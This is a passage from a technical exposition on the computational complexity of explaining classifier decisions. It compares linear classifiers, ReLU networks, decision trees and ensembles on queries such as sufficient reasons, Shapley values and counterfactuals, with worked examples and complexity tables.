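The exchange argument works here too. Suppose a set contains feature $j$ but not feature $i$, and $i$ has the higher score. Feature $i$ is free, so with probability 1/2 it takes the other value and reduces the margin by $s_i$. If the set contains $i$ instead, $j$ is free and with probability 1/2 reduces the margin by only $s_j$. Replacing $j$ with $i$ therefore cannot lower the probability that the decision stays the same. If the classifier has small integer weights, dynamic programming computes each probability exactly, so we can find a minimum δ-sufficient reason in polynomial time by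 sorting the features by score and counting.

The argument requires every feature to have the same probability of being 1. Suppose feature 1 has weight 5, feature 2 has weight 4, both are 1, and the threshold is 9, so the label stays the same only if both features stay 1. If feature 1 has probability 0.99 of being 1 and feature 2 has probability 0.5, then fixing feature 1 preserves the decision with probability 0.5. Fixing feature 2, which has the lower score, preserves it with probability 0.99. Subercaseaux and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm exists for features with different probabilities.

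### A threshold chosen at random

For long weights, one could try to estimate the probabilities by sampling. This works unless one of them is extremely close to $\delta$, because no reasonable number of samples can then show on which side it falls. Subercaseaux and colleagues avoid the problem by relaxing the threshold. A bank customer who asks for a reason that holds in 95% of cases, they argue, would hardly object to one that holds in 94.9997%. Their algorithm returns a minimum δ\*-sufficient reason for some δ\* between $\delta - \varepsilon$ and $\delta + \varepsilon$. It has four steps:

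1. Draw δ\* at random from this range.
2. Sort the features by score.
3. Use binary search to look for the smallest $k$ such that fixing the top $k$ features preserves the decision with probability at least δ\*, estimating each probability by sampling.
4. Return those $k$ features and δ\*.

With $d$ features, the search compares δ\* with only about $\log d$ probabilities, so the random choice makes it unlikely that δ\* falls too close to any of them. The algorithm succeeds with probability $1 - \gamma$ and runs in time proportional to $d/(\varepsilon^2\gamma^2)$, up to logarithmic factors.

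A bank that must not overstate its guarantee can shift the range upwards so that $\delta^*$ is never below $\delta$. If a customer mainly wants a short reason, shifting the range downwards gives one at most as long as a minimum $\delta$-sufficient reason.

However, a small change in $\delta$ can greatly change the length of an explanation. Subercaseaux and colleagues show that for any $\delta$ and any small increase in it, the minimum size grows by a factor of almost $\sqrt{d}$ for some linear classifiers with $d$ features. The algorithm is also slower in practice than its formula suggests. The paper describes it as already computationally demanding for 500 features with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, where the formula requires more than a hundred million samples at each step of the search.

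### Why the same relaxation fails for networks

For a ReLU network, choosing the features is hard as well. A δ-sufficient reason with at most $k$ features exists if there is a set $S$ of that size such that most completions, as set by $\delta$, keep the label. Problems of this "there is … such that for most …" form belong to **NP^PP**, the class of problems that NP could solve with a counting oracle. By Toda's theorem, this class includes Σ₂ᵖ. Wäldchen, MacDonald and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding a minimum δ-sufficient reason for a neural network is NP^PP-hard. With the same oracle, finding one for a linear classifier would take only sorting and a few counts.

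Approximating the minimum size is also hard. Subercaseaux and colleagues report that Wäldchen and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always comes within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the minimum, for any $\alpha > 0$. As with ordinary sufficient reasons, an efficient algorithm can therefore do little better in the worst case than return all the features. A similar limit holds for networks when $\delta$ is relaxed, under the slightly stronger assumption that satisfiability cannot be solved in only slightly more than polynomial time.

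Settling for a minimal δ-sufficient reason does not help either. The deletion algorithm can fail to find one because fixing another feature can lower the probability of keeping the label, even in a linear classifier. In the six-feature example, fixing feature 1 preserves the label in 24 of 32 completions, or 75%. Also fixing feature 5, at its unfavourable value of 0, preserves it in 11 of 16, or 69%.

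In a network, this can leave the deletion algorithm stuck. Suppose a network with four features follows these rules:

- If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both 1, the output is "$x_3$ OR $x_4$".
- If exactly one of them is 1, the output is $x_3$.
- If both are 0, the output is 1.

Let the input be all ones and let $\delta$ be 0.65. If the algorithm frees features 4 and 3 first, it reaches {1, 2}, which preserves the label with probability 0.75. Freeing either remaining feature lowers this to 0.625, so the algorithm stops. But freeing both gives a probability of 0.6875, so the empty set is a 0.65-sufficient reason. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that this cannot happen with a linear classifier, where if no single feature can be dropped, no group of features can be either.

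The search is hard for networks even when the probabilities are easy to compute. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues take the probabilities from a fixed dataset, so running the network on a limited number of inputs gives each probability exactly. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a minimal δ-sufficient reason for a network's decision. Under the same assumption, no such algorithm can approximate the minimum size within a bounded factor, even if the dataset contains a single input. Finding a minimal reason becomes tractable in this setting when the probability is averaged over all inputs instead of computed for one decision.

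### Linear rules as a substitute

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) replace the intractable problem with one that solvers can handle. They explain an input $x$ with a linear rule that has at most $k$ nonzero weights and matches the network's output exactly on $x$. They judge the rule by its *relevance error*. For a classifier, this is the probability that the network's decision on a random input differs from its decision on $x$, given that the rule has the same value on both. Unless the weights can cancel each other out, the rule has the same value on both exactly when the random input agrees with $x$ on the rule's features. An error of 0.02 then corresponds to a 0.98-sufficient reason, except that the random inputs need not come from coin tosses.

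Minimising this error for ReLU networks is also NP^PP-hard. The proof adapts the copying trick from the minimum-reason proof. To stop a rule from exploiting certain features, it replaces each of them with the parity of $k + 1$ copies (whether the number of ones among them is odd or even). A rule with $k$ features leaves at least one copy free, so the parity is still equally likely to be odd or even.

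Koriche and colleagues instead minimise the *fidelity error*, the average squared difference between the rule and the network over random inputs near $x$, scaled so that a wrong label counts as 1. In these inputs, each feature keeps its value with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\sigma})$, where a larger $\sigma$ means a closer neighbourhood. They prove that

$$\text{relevance error} \le (1 + e^{-\sigma})^k \times \text{fidelity error}.$$

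The factor is the inverse of the probability that a random neighbour agrees with $x$ on $k$ features. If a fifth of neighbours do, their average error is at most five times the overall average. For $k = 5$, the factor is 32 for coin tosses ($\sigma = 0$), 4.8 for $\sigma = 1$ and 1.9 for $\sigma = 2$.

One study tested two methods on ReLU networks trained on 16 datasets with between 12 and 1,652 binary features. One method used an exact solver, and the other made repeated small adjustments, keeping only $k$ weights after each step. With $k = 5$, $\sigma = 1$ and 5,000 samples per explanation, the solver proved its rule optimal within two minutes for every input with up to 69 features, but for only 2 of 60 inputs with 149 features or more. The adjustment method produced rules that were almost as good in at most 0.14 seconds, though it ran on a graphics processor.

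"Optimal" here refers to the fidelity error on the sample, so the solver does not prove that the relevance error is as small as possible. On the eight classification datasets, the relevance error of the solver's rules ranged from 0.7% on a credit dataset to 22.5% on the Nomao dataset. The theoretical guarantee was much weaker. For the credit dataset, the fidelity error of 0.107 implies only that the relevance error is below about 51%, and for Nomao the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 100%.

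The popular tool LIME also fits a linear rule to nearby inputs, but it does not require the rule to match the network on $x$ itself. Its rule did not match on any of the 160 inputs tested, and its relevance error was higher than the solver's on 15 of the 16 datasets and equal on the other. Requiring an exact match on $x$ therefore improved the explanations, even though these methods solve only a substitute for the original problem.

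### Shapley values

Many practitioners explain decisions by giving each feature a share of the credit. The SHAP tool mentioned earlier bases these shares on Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when the features in $S$ have their current values and the others are random. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

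$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

This is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ is revealed, averaged over all orders of revealing the features.

For the weighted sum of a linear classifier, the change is the same in every order, so if the features are independent,

$$\phi_i = w_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i]\big).$$

In the six-feature example with coin tosses, the values are 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, −0.5 and −0.5, each half of its feature's score. They add up to 6, the difference between the actual sum of 10 and the average sum of 4.

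Computing Shapley values for the *label* is hard even for a linear classifier. The values always add up to the actual output minus the average output. In the example, their sum is $1 - 29/64 = 35/64$, so 29 of the 64 inputs have label 1. An algorithm that computed the values exactly would therefore solve the completion-counting problem.

Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing Shapley values is also #P-hard for logistic regression, a linear model that passes its weighted sum through a sigmoid to produce a probability, even if all features are independent. When the weights are large, the sigmoid is almost a step from 0 to 1, so the average output is very close to the proportion of inputs with label 1. Whether Shapley values are easy to compute for a linear model therefore depends on whether one explains its sum or its decision.

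The choice of $v$ also matters. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three versions:

- *Baseline* SHAP gives unknown features fixed reference values.
- *Interventional* SHAP draws the unknown features at random without regard to the known ones.
- *Conditional* SHAP draws them from the distribution that remains once the known values are given.

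For linear regression, whose output is the weighted sum itself, the first two can be computed in polynomial time, even for a broad family of distributions with dependent features. Conditional SHAP can be computed in polynomial time if the features are independent, but is NP-hard if the distribution comes from a dataset.

Marzouk and colleagues report that computing SHAP values is hard for neural networks, such as ReLU networks, even in very simple settings, including for baseline SHAP. Explaining the final sum instead of the decision does not make this easier, because a ReLU network's final sum can itself be the 0 or 1 that a logical formula produces. The Shapley values then give the number of assignments that satisfy the formula.

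As with completion counts, sampling gives Shapley values with a small additive error for either kind of model when the features are independent. The estimate for feature $i$ is the average change in output when that feature takes its current value, over repeated draws of a random feature order and random values for the unknown features. For an output between 0 and 1, about 106,000 repetitions per feature give an error of at most 0.01 with 99% confidence.

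## Does the ranking hold for explanations of the whole model, and where do decision trees fall?

Most of the queries so far concern a single decision. An auditor may also want to know about the classifier as a whole, such as whether it ever uses an applicant's gender. Researchers call explanations of one decision *local* and explanations of the whole model *global*. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues studied local interpretability and noted that their framework would extend to global queries. Bassan and colleagues extended it in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. For most of the global queries they studied, linear classifiers and ReLU networks are in the same complexity class.

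### One global reason instead of many

A *global sufficient reason* is a set $S$ of features that is a sufficient reason for the label of every input:

$$M(x) = M(z) \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } z \text{ that agree on } S.$$

Anyone who knows the values of the features in $S$ can therefore predict the label. In the loan example, two facts were enough to explain one rejection, but a global sufficient reason has to include all five features. Savings, for example, change the decision for an applicant with only a steady job, because they raise the sum from 4 to 6. The payment record changes the decision for an applicant with a job and a good income, whose sum is 7 without a missed payment and 4 with one.

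A feature can also have a nonzero weight and never change the classification. Suppose a linear classifier has weights 4, 4, 4 and 1 and a threshold of 6. The first three features can total 0, 4, 8 or 12, and adding 1 never carries the sum across the threshold. The first three features are therefore a global sufficient reason.

Let us say that a feature *matters* if there is at least one input on which flipping it alone changes the label. One decision can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason. It consists of the features that matter, for two reasons:

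- A global sufficient reason must contain every feature that matters. If flipping feature $i$ changes the label of some input, then two inputs that differ only in $i$ have different labels, so no set without $i$ is sufficient.
- The features that matter are sufficient together. If two inputs agree on all of them, one can turn the first input into the second by flipping the other features one at a time, and none of these flips changes the label.

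The minimal global reason is therefore also the minimum one, and the deletion algorithm finds it in whatever order it tries the features.

### Why a linear classifier loses its advantage

For a single input, one comparison between a feature's score and the margin shows whether flipping that feature changes the label. The global question is whether any input at all has a small enough margin. If a feature has weight $w > 0$ and the threshold is $t$, it matters exactly when the other features can produce a total $T$ with

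$$t - w \le T < t.$$

A small weight makes this range narrow, and the other features can have up to $2^{n-1}$ different totals. Bassan and colleagues use this to encode *Subset Sum*, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether any subset of a list of whole numbers adds up to a given target. They use the numbers as weights, add one feature of weight 1/2, and set the threshold 1/4 above the target.

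For the numbers 3, 5 and 9 and the target 11, the threshold is 11.25. The extra feature matters only if the others can total at least 10.75 and less than 11.25, which means exactly 11. Their possible totals are 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17, so the extra feature does not matter. It would matter if the target were 12, because 3 + 9 = 12.

If some subset sums to the target, all the other features matter too. Adding a feature outside the subset takes the total past the threshold, and so does adding back a feature inside the subset when the extra feature is already 1. With $n$ numbers, the minimum global reason therefore has $n + 1$ features if a subset sums to the target and at most $n$ otherwise. This makes it coNP-hard to decide whether a linear classifier has a global sufficient reason with at most $k$ features. The problem is also in coNP, because a "no" answer has a short proof that lists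 $k + 1$ features, each with an input on which flipping it changes the label.

The global task is also coNP-complete for ReLU networks, because the same kind of proof works for them and linear classifiers are a special case. It is therefore easier than the local task, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A program can call a solver once per feature to look for an input on which flipping that feature changes the label, instead of searching through sets of features.

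### The full comparison

Bassan and colleagues also study two queries about single features. A feature is *necessary* for a decision if every sufficient reason contains it, which happens exactly when flipping it alone reverses the decision. It is *redundant* if no minimal sufficient reason contains it. A feature is globally necessary or globally redundant if the property holds for every input. For example, an auditor checking that a classifier never uses gender is checking that gender is globally redundant.

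| Query | Linear, local | Linear, global | ReLU, local | ReLU, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a sufficient reason | in P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | in P | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Redundant feature | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Necessary feature | in P | in P | in P | coNP-complete |
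| Completion count | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Π₂ᵖ is related to Σ₂ᵖ as coNP is to NP. The global completion count measures how often two random inputs that agree on $S$ have the same label. If $S$ is empty and a share $p$ of all inputs has label 1, this frequency is $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Solving for the share gives two candidates, $p$ and $1-p$, so the global count is about as hard to compute as the local one.

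The two families differ on only one of the five global queries, necessity, which is easier for linear classifiers. For these, it is enough to check whether the lowest and highest totals of the other features both lie in the range above. If they do, the label depends on this one feature alone, so the answer is positive only for trivial linear classifiers that copy or negate a single feature.

The table also shows that deciding whether a feature is redundant for one decision, a local query, is coNP-complete for linear classifiers, by the same Subset Sum construction. The search described earlier lists minimal sufficient reasons with only a short wait between each, but a particular feature may not appear until exponentially many reasons have been listed.

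### Small weights separate the families again

Subset Sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits. If a linear classifier has small integer weights, a program can check whether a feature matters by building a table of the totals the other features can reach, like the table used for counting completions. It needs one such table per feature, which is feasible on an ordinary computer.

Checking whether a feature ever matters remains hard for ReLU networks even when the weights are small. Take a network that computes "$\varphi$ AND $z$" for some logical formula $\varphi$ and an extra feature $z$. The feature $z$ matters exactly when $\varphi$ is satisfiable, and the circuit-copying construction needs only small weights. (Flipping $z$ changes the label of every input exactly when $\varphi$ is a tautology, which is how Bassan and colleagues prove that global necessity is hard for networks.)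 The two families therefore differ in practice, even though both are classed as "coNP-complete".

### Averaging over inputs

A global sufficient reason has to include a feature that decides a single input out of $2^n$. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues note that such reasons often span nearly all the features, which makes them less informative. They therefore study a *global δ-sufficient reason*, a set $S$ for which

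$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\Pr_z\big[M(z) = M(x) \mid z \text{ agrees with } x \text{ on } S\big]\Big] \ge \delta.$$

Here $x$ and $z$ are both random inputs. The expression in the outer brackets is the probability used for local δ-sufficient reasons, and $v(S)$ is its average over all inputs.

As described earlier, fixing another feature can lower the local probability, which can leave the deletion algorithm stuck. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, give an example with three features, in which the label is 0 exactly when two of the features are 1. If the input is all ones and each free feature is a coin toss, the two measures behave as follows:

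| Number of features fixed | Local probability for the all-ones input | Average $v(S)$ over all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.531 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The average rises with every feature fixed, and Bassan and colleagues prove that it never falls, for any model and any distribution of inputs.

The proof for yes/no features looks at a group of inputs that agree on $S$. If a share $p$ of the group has label 1, two random members have the same label with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Fixing one more feature splits the group into two parts, which contain shares $P_1$ and $P_0$ of the group and in which shares $g_1$ and $g_0$ have label 1. The average probability of a match then increases by

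$$2\,P_1P_0\,(g_1 - g_0)^2,$$

which is never negative. Fixing a feature at an unfavourable value may lower the probability for one input, but the inputs with the other value more than make up for it, or at least balance it.

This restores the deletion algorithm's guarantee of a minimal result. If $v(S)$ would fall below $\delta$ whichever single feature is removed, it would also fall below $\delta$ if any group of features were removed. The minimal result may not be unique. In the example with $\delta = 0.6$, each of the three pairs of features is a minimal global reason. For some models with $n$ features, the number of minimal global reasons grows in proportion to $2^n/\sqrt{n}$.

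### What a fixed dataset makes easy

The algorithm still needs the value of $v(S)$, which is #P-hard to compute for both linear classifiers and ReLU networks when the average runs over all inputs. Bassan and colleagues show that averaging over a fixed dataset removes this obstacle. A program can run the model once on each stored input and record the labels. For any set $S$, it then groups the stored inputs that agree on $S$ and computes how often two members of a group have the same label. With 100 features, the deletion algorithm needs at most about 5,000 such groupings, even if it searches for the best feature to free at every step.

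Finding a minimal global δ-sufficient reason over a dataset therefore takes polynomial time for any model that can label an input in polynomial time. Linear classifiers and ReLU networks tie again, but this time the task is easy for both.

However, the guarantee covers only the stored inputs. If every applicant in a bank's records has a different account number, that number alone is a global sufficient reason over the dataset, even with $\delta = 1$, because it identifies a single stored applicant. This holds even if the classifier ignores account numbers. Several yes/no features together can have the same effect, since 20 of them allow more than a million patterns. An auditor could not use such a reason to establish which features the classifier uses. The minimal global reason over all possible inputs never contains a feature that the classifier ignores, but finding it is the coNP-hard problem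 described earlier.

Explaining a single decision stays hard for networks even when the dataset contains only one input. This result concerns mixed inputs, which take their fixed features from the input being explained and their free features from the stored one. The network can give these mixtures any labels, whereas the global algorithm uses only the labels of stored inputs.

Averaging would not by itself make the problem monotone if it included such mixtures. Suppose a dataset contains the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a network outputs 1 when its two features are equal. With no features fixed, replacing one stored input with another always preserves the label. With feature 1 fixed, the label is preserved only half the time, because half of the combinations are mixtures such as (0, 1), which have label 0. The contrast between global and local explanations over a dataset therefore depends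 partly on which inputs the definitions allow.

A minimal global reason is not necessarily the smallest one. If the features are independent, a greedy algorithm that keeps adding the most useful feature finds a global reason of either kind whose size is within a guaranteed factor of the smallest. For contrastive reasons, that factor is at most logarithmic in the size of the dataset. Real datasets seldom have independent features, so this guarantee applies less widely than the one for minimal reasons.

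### Decision trees

If complexity gave a single scale of interpretability, a third family of models would have a fixed place on it. Decision trees are a natural test, because people often regard them as easy to interpret. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the label. Barceló and colleagues compared trees with linear classifiers on the four local queries. The last row of the table comes from *Local vs. Global Interpretability*:

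| Query | Decision tree | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | in P | in P |
| Checking a sufficient reason | in P | in P |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | in P |
| Completion count | in P | #P-complete |
| Minimum global sufficient reason | in P | coNP-complete |

Counting is easy for trees because every input ends at exactly one leaf. With $n$ features, none of them fixed, a leaf reached after $d$ tests accounts for $2^{n-d}$ inputs, so adding these counts over the leaves labeled 1 gives the completion count. A linear classifier does not divide its inputs into a short list of separate cases in this way.

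The global query is also easy for trees. A set $S$ is not a global sufficient reason exactly when two leaves with different labels have paths that do not conflict on any feature in $S$. A tree with 1,000 leaves has fewer than 500,000 pairs to check. The deletion algorithm repeats this check once per feature and ends with a minimal global sufficient reason. This is also the minimum one, because the minimal reason is unique.

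For a single decision, the same algorithm finds a minimal sufficient reason quickly, but finding a minimum one requires choosing the fewest features that rule out every leaf with the other label. Fixing a feature at its value in the input rules out any leaf whose path requires a different value. One feature may rule out many leaves, and the best choice depends on which others are fixed.

### The dominating-set proof

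Barceló and colleagues prove that this choice is NP-hard by a reduction from the dominating set problem on directed graphs. A *dominating set* is a set of vertices such that every vertex outside it has an incoming edge from a vertex inside it. Deciding whether a directed graph has one with at most $k$ vertices is NP-complete, even if the graph has no cycles. The vertices of a directed graph without cycles can be numbered so that every edge leads from a lower number to a higher one.

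The reduction builds a tree with one feature per vertex and explains its decision on the all-ones input. The tree tests the vertices from the highest number down until it reaches one with value 0. It then tests the vertices with edges into that vertex and outputs 1 if any of them has value 1. For a graph with the edges 1→2, 1→3 and 3→4, the rules are:

| First vertex with value 0, counting down from 4 | Output 1 if |
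|---|---|
| 4 | vertex 3 is 1 |
| 3 | vertex 1 is 1 |
| 2 | vertex 1 is 1 |
| 1 | never |
| none | always |

A set of features fixed at 1 is a sufficient reason exactly when the corresponding vertices form a dominating set. If they do, the first vertex with value 0 is outside the set, so it has an incoming edge from a vertex fixed at 1, and the output is 1. If they do not, some vertex $v$ outside the set has no incoming edge from the set. Setting $v$ and all lower-numbered free features to 0, and the higher-numbered ones to 1, makes the tree stop at $v$ and output 0. In the example, {1, 3} is a minimum sufficient reason, and no single vertex is enough.

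The order of the tests keeps the tree small, because the tree checks only one vertex for each input. The order also ensures that no path tests the same feature twice, since edges into a vertex come only from lower-numbered vertices.

### No single scale

Linear classifiers rank above decision trees for minimum sufficient reasons but below them for counting and for global reasons, so no single ranking fits all these queries. ReLU networks rank below trees on all five queries in the table, assuming the usual separations between complexity classes, but their position relative to linear classifiers depends on whether the query is local or global.

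Trees also lose part of their advantage when a local reason is allowed to fail with some probability. Arenas and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds even a minimal local δ-sufficient reason for a tree. The global version is again easier. *Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that when the features are independent, an algorithm can find a minimal global δ-sufficient reason for a tree in polynomial time, because independence lets it compute the averages exactly.

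These comparisons measure time against the size of the model, which favours trees, because a tree can be far larger than a linear classifier that makes the same decisions. For example, a linear classifier might have 100 features of weight 1 and a threshold of 50. Its label is never certain until at least 50 features are known, so every leaf of an equivalent tree comes after at least 50 tests. The tree therefore has at least $2^{50}$ leaves, while the linear classifier needs only 100 weights and a threshold.

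## Between one linear unit and a deep network, where does the difficulty begin?

The hardness proofs described so far for ReLU networks use one hidden unit per edge of a graph or per gate of a circuit, so the networks grow with the problem. A linear classifier has no hidden units. Working upward from zero hidden units shows how many it takes for the queries to become hard, and which other properties of a network matter.

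### One hidden unit

A network with a single hidden unit outputs 1 when

$$c \cdot \text{relu}(a \cdot x + b) + d \ge 0,$$

where $a \cdot x$ is the weighted sum $a_1x_1 + \dots + a_nx_n$. If $c$ is positive, the condition is $\text{relu}(a \cdot x + b) \ge -d/c$. This always holds if $-d/c$ is zero or negative, and otherwise it means $a \cdot x + b \ge -d/c$. If $c$ is negative, the condition is $\text{relu}(a \cdot x + b) \le d/|c|$. This never holds if $d$ is negative, and otherwise it means $a \cdot x + b \le d/|c|$. If $c$ is zero, the label is constant. The network is therefore a linear classifier or gives every input the same label, and sorting the features still works.

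A network with one unit per layer is a linear classifier or a constant, however many layers it has. Each layer applies a monotone function to a single number, starting with $a \cdot x$, so the final output is also a monotone function of $a \cdot x$. The inputs with label 1 are therefore those on one side of a threshold.

### Two hidden units

Two units can measure the distance between a weighted sum and a target $t$:

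$$\text{relu}(a \cdot x - t) + \text{relu}(t - a \cdot x) = |a \cdot x - t|.$$

If both units have output weight −1 and the final threshold is 0, the label is 1 exactly when $a \cdot x = t$. Suppose there are four features with weights 3, 4, 5 and 9, and the target $t$ is 12. The all-zeros input has label 0, and flipping a feature to 1 adds its weight to $a \cdot x$. Flipping the features with weights 3 and 9 gives 12, as does flipping those with weights 3, 4 and 5, so the nearest counterfactual is at distance 2. If the target is 11, no subset of the weights sums to it, so all 16 inputs have label 0.

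Deciding whether any counterfactual exists therefore means solving Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem used earlier for global reasons. So the nearest-counterfactual query is NP-complete for networks with two hidden units, and no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the distance within any factor unless P = NP. Checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete, because the empty set is sufficient for the all-zeros input exactly when no subset of the weights sums to the target. The minimum-reason query is at least as hard, since with $k = 0$ it amounts to checking whether the empty set is sufficient. All three queries are therefore tractable with one hidden unit but, unless P = NP, intractable with two.

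### Small weights and few units

Subset Sum is hard only when the numbers are long. If the weights are small integers, a table like the one used for counting completions finds the nearest counterfactual. For each total, the table records the fewest flips that reach it. In the example with target 12, it looks like this (the columns for totals above 12 are left out):

| Weights used so far | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
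|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – | 2 | – | – | – |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 5, 9 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Adding the weight 9 lowers the entry for 12 from three flips to two.

The method extends to any fixed number $m$ of hidden units. Each unit has its own weighted sum, so the table needs an entry for every combination of $m$ sums. The algorithm adds one feature at a time and then computes the network's label once for each combination that it reached. The answer is the smallest number of flips among the combinations with the other label. If there are $n$ features and the weights are integers between $-W$ and $W$, each sum can take at most $nW + 1$ values, so there are at most

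$$(nW + 1)^m$$

combinations. This is polynomial in $n$ and $W$ for any fixed $m$, but the exponent grows with the number of units. With 100 features and weights of at most 10, two units give about a million combinations, three give a billion, and ten give $10^{30}$.

If the table stores the number of completions instead of the fewest flips, the same method can count completions and check whether a proposed set is a sufficient reason. The deletion algorithm can then find a minimal reason in polynomial time. The minimum-reason query drops from Σ₂ᵖ to NP because the method can check a proposed set in polynomial time, although the table does not directly give a minimum reason.

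The sums in the first hidden layer determine everything the later layers compute, so the method needs only that layer to be narrow and have small weights. Any number of layers of any width can follow, because the algorithm runs them once for each combination of sums.

Both restrictions are necessary. The Subset Sum network has only two hidden units, but its weights take many bits to write. The Vertex Cover network has weights of −1 but one hidden unit per edge.

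### Ensembles of linear classifiers

Practitioners often combine several models into an ensemble that classifies by vote. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) asked how the number, size and type of models affect the computation needed to explain the ensemble.

An ensemble of linear classifiers is itself a small ReLU network. Let $z$ be a member's weighted sum plus its bias, scaled so that all weights and biases are integers. Its vote is then

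$$\text{relu}(z + 1) - \text{relu}(z),$$

which is 1 if $z \ge 0$ and 0 if $z \le -1$. An ensemble with $k$ members therefore needs one hidden layer of $2k$ units.

Finding the nearest counterfactual is NP-complete even for an ensemble with two members. Bassan and colleagues again use Subset Sum. One member votes 1 if the total is below the target, and the other votes 1 if it is above. A tie counts as label 1, so the ensemble outputs 0 only when the total equals the target and both members vote 0. The all-zeros input has label 1, so a counterfactual for it is a subset of the numbers that adds up to the target.

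For the minimum sufficient reason, they prove Σ₂ᵖ-hardness for ensembles with five members. Their proof starts from a game-like version of Subset Sum with two lists of numbers. The problem is to decide whether one can choose numbers from the first list so that no choice from the second brings the total to the target. Suppose the first list is 2, 5, the second is 3, 4, and the target is 7. Choosing nothing from the first list fails, because 3 + 4 = 7. Choosing 2 works, because no selection from the second list adds up to 5. In the ensemble, the fixed features represent the first choice and the free features represent the second. To help ensure that the fixed features come from the first list, the proof multiplies every number by $2n + 1$, where $n$ is the combined length of the lists, and adds 1 to those in the first list. The remainder after dividing a total by $2n + 1$ then equals the number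 of first-list numbers in it.

An ensemble of five linear classifiers corresponds to a network with one hidden layer of ten ReLU units, so the minimum-reason query is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for networks this small. The proof again requires weights with many digits. For an ensemble of two, the query is coNP-hard, so it is still intractable.

Ensembles of decision trees behave differently:

| Query | Linear members | Decision trees |
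|---|---|---|
| Nearest counterfactual | NP-complete with 2 | polynomial for any fixed number |
| Checking a sufficient reason | coNP-complete with 2 | polynomial for any fixed number |
| Minimum sufficient reason | Σ₂ᵖ-complete with 5 | NP-hard with 1 |
| Completion count | #P-complete with 1 | polynomial for any fixed number |

With trees, a program can check every combination of one leaf from each tree. If the paths to the chosen leaves do not conflict, all inputs that follow them receive the same votes. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, which a computer can check, but 100 trees with only eight leaves each give about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. This advice concerns only the computation needed for explanation. Random forests commonly have a hundred trees or more,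 which is far too many for this method.

The problem can stay hard even when every member is small, if there can be many members. Given a graph with $m$ edges, we can build an ensemble with one linear classifier per edge, which votes 1 if at least one end of the edge is in the chosen set of vertices, and $m - 1$ members that always vote 0. A majority requires all $m$ edge classifiers to vote 1, so the ensemble outputs 1 exactly when the set is a vertex cover. Each member uses at most two features and has weights of 1, but finding the nearest counterfactual is still NP-complete. Bassan and colleagues prove similar results for all the queries in the table, with members of constant size.

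### Additive and monotone networks

One can limit a network's form instead of its size. The neural additive models described earlier give each feature its own small network and add the outputs. With yes/no features, such a model is a linear classifier, because each small network has only two possible inputs. With numerical features, finding the worst output of one small network can be hard. But Bassan and colleagues place the minimum-reason query for these models in FP^NP, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial number of calls to an NP solver. For general ReLU networks, a polynomial number of calls is believed to be insufficient.

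Another common restriction is monotonicity. For example, a bank may require that a higher income never turns an approval into a rejection. Checking a sufficient reason for a monotone classifier takes only two runs, one with all free features at their lowest values and one with them at their highest. If both runs give the same label, every completion in between has that label too.

*Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* combines this check with the deletion algorithm. In its example, a student's final score is the larger of two numbers, the mark for an optional project and a weighted average:

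$$0.3 \times \text{quiz} + 0.6 \times \text{exam} + 0.1 \times \text{homework}.$$

All marks range from 0 to 10, and an A requires a score of at least 9. A student with 10 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 for homework and no project scores 9.5. The algorithm looks for a minimal reason for the A:

| Feature freed | Lowest possible score | Lowest grade | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | 6.5 | C | keep |
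| Exam | 3.5 | E | keep |
| Homework | 9.0 | A | free |
| Project | 9.0 | A | free |

The quiz and exam marks together are a minimal sufficient reason. With $n$ features, the algorithm runs the classifier $2n$ times and uses no information about how the classifier works.

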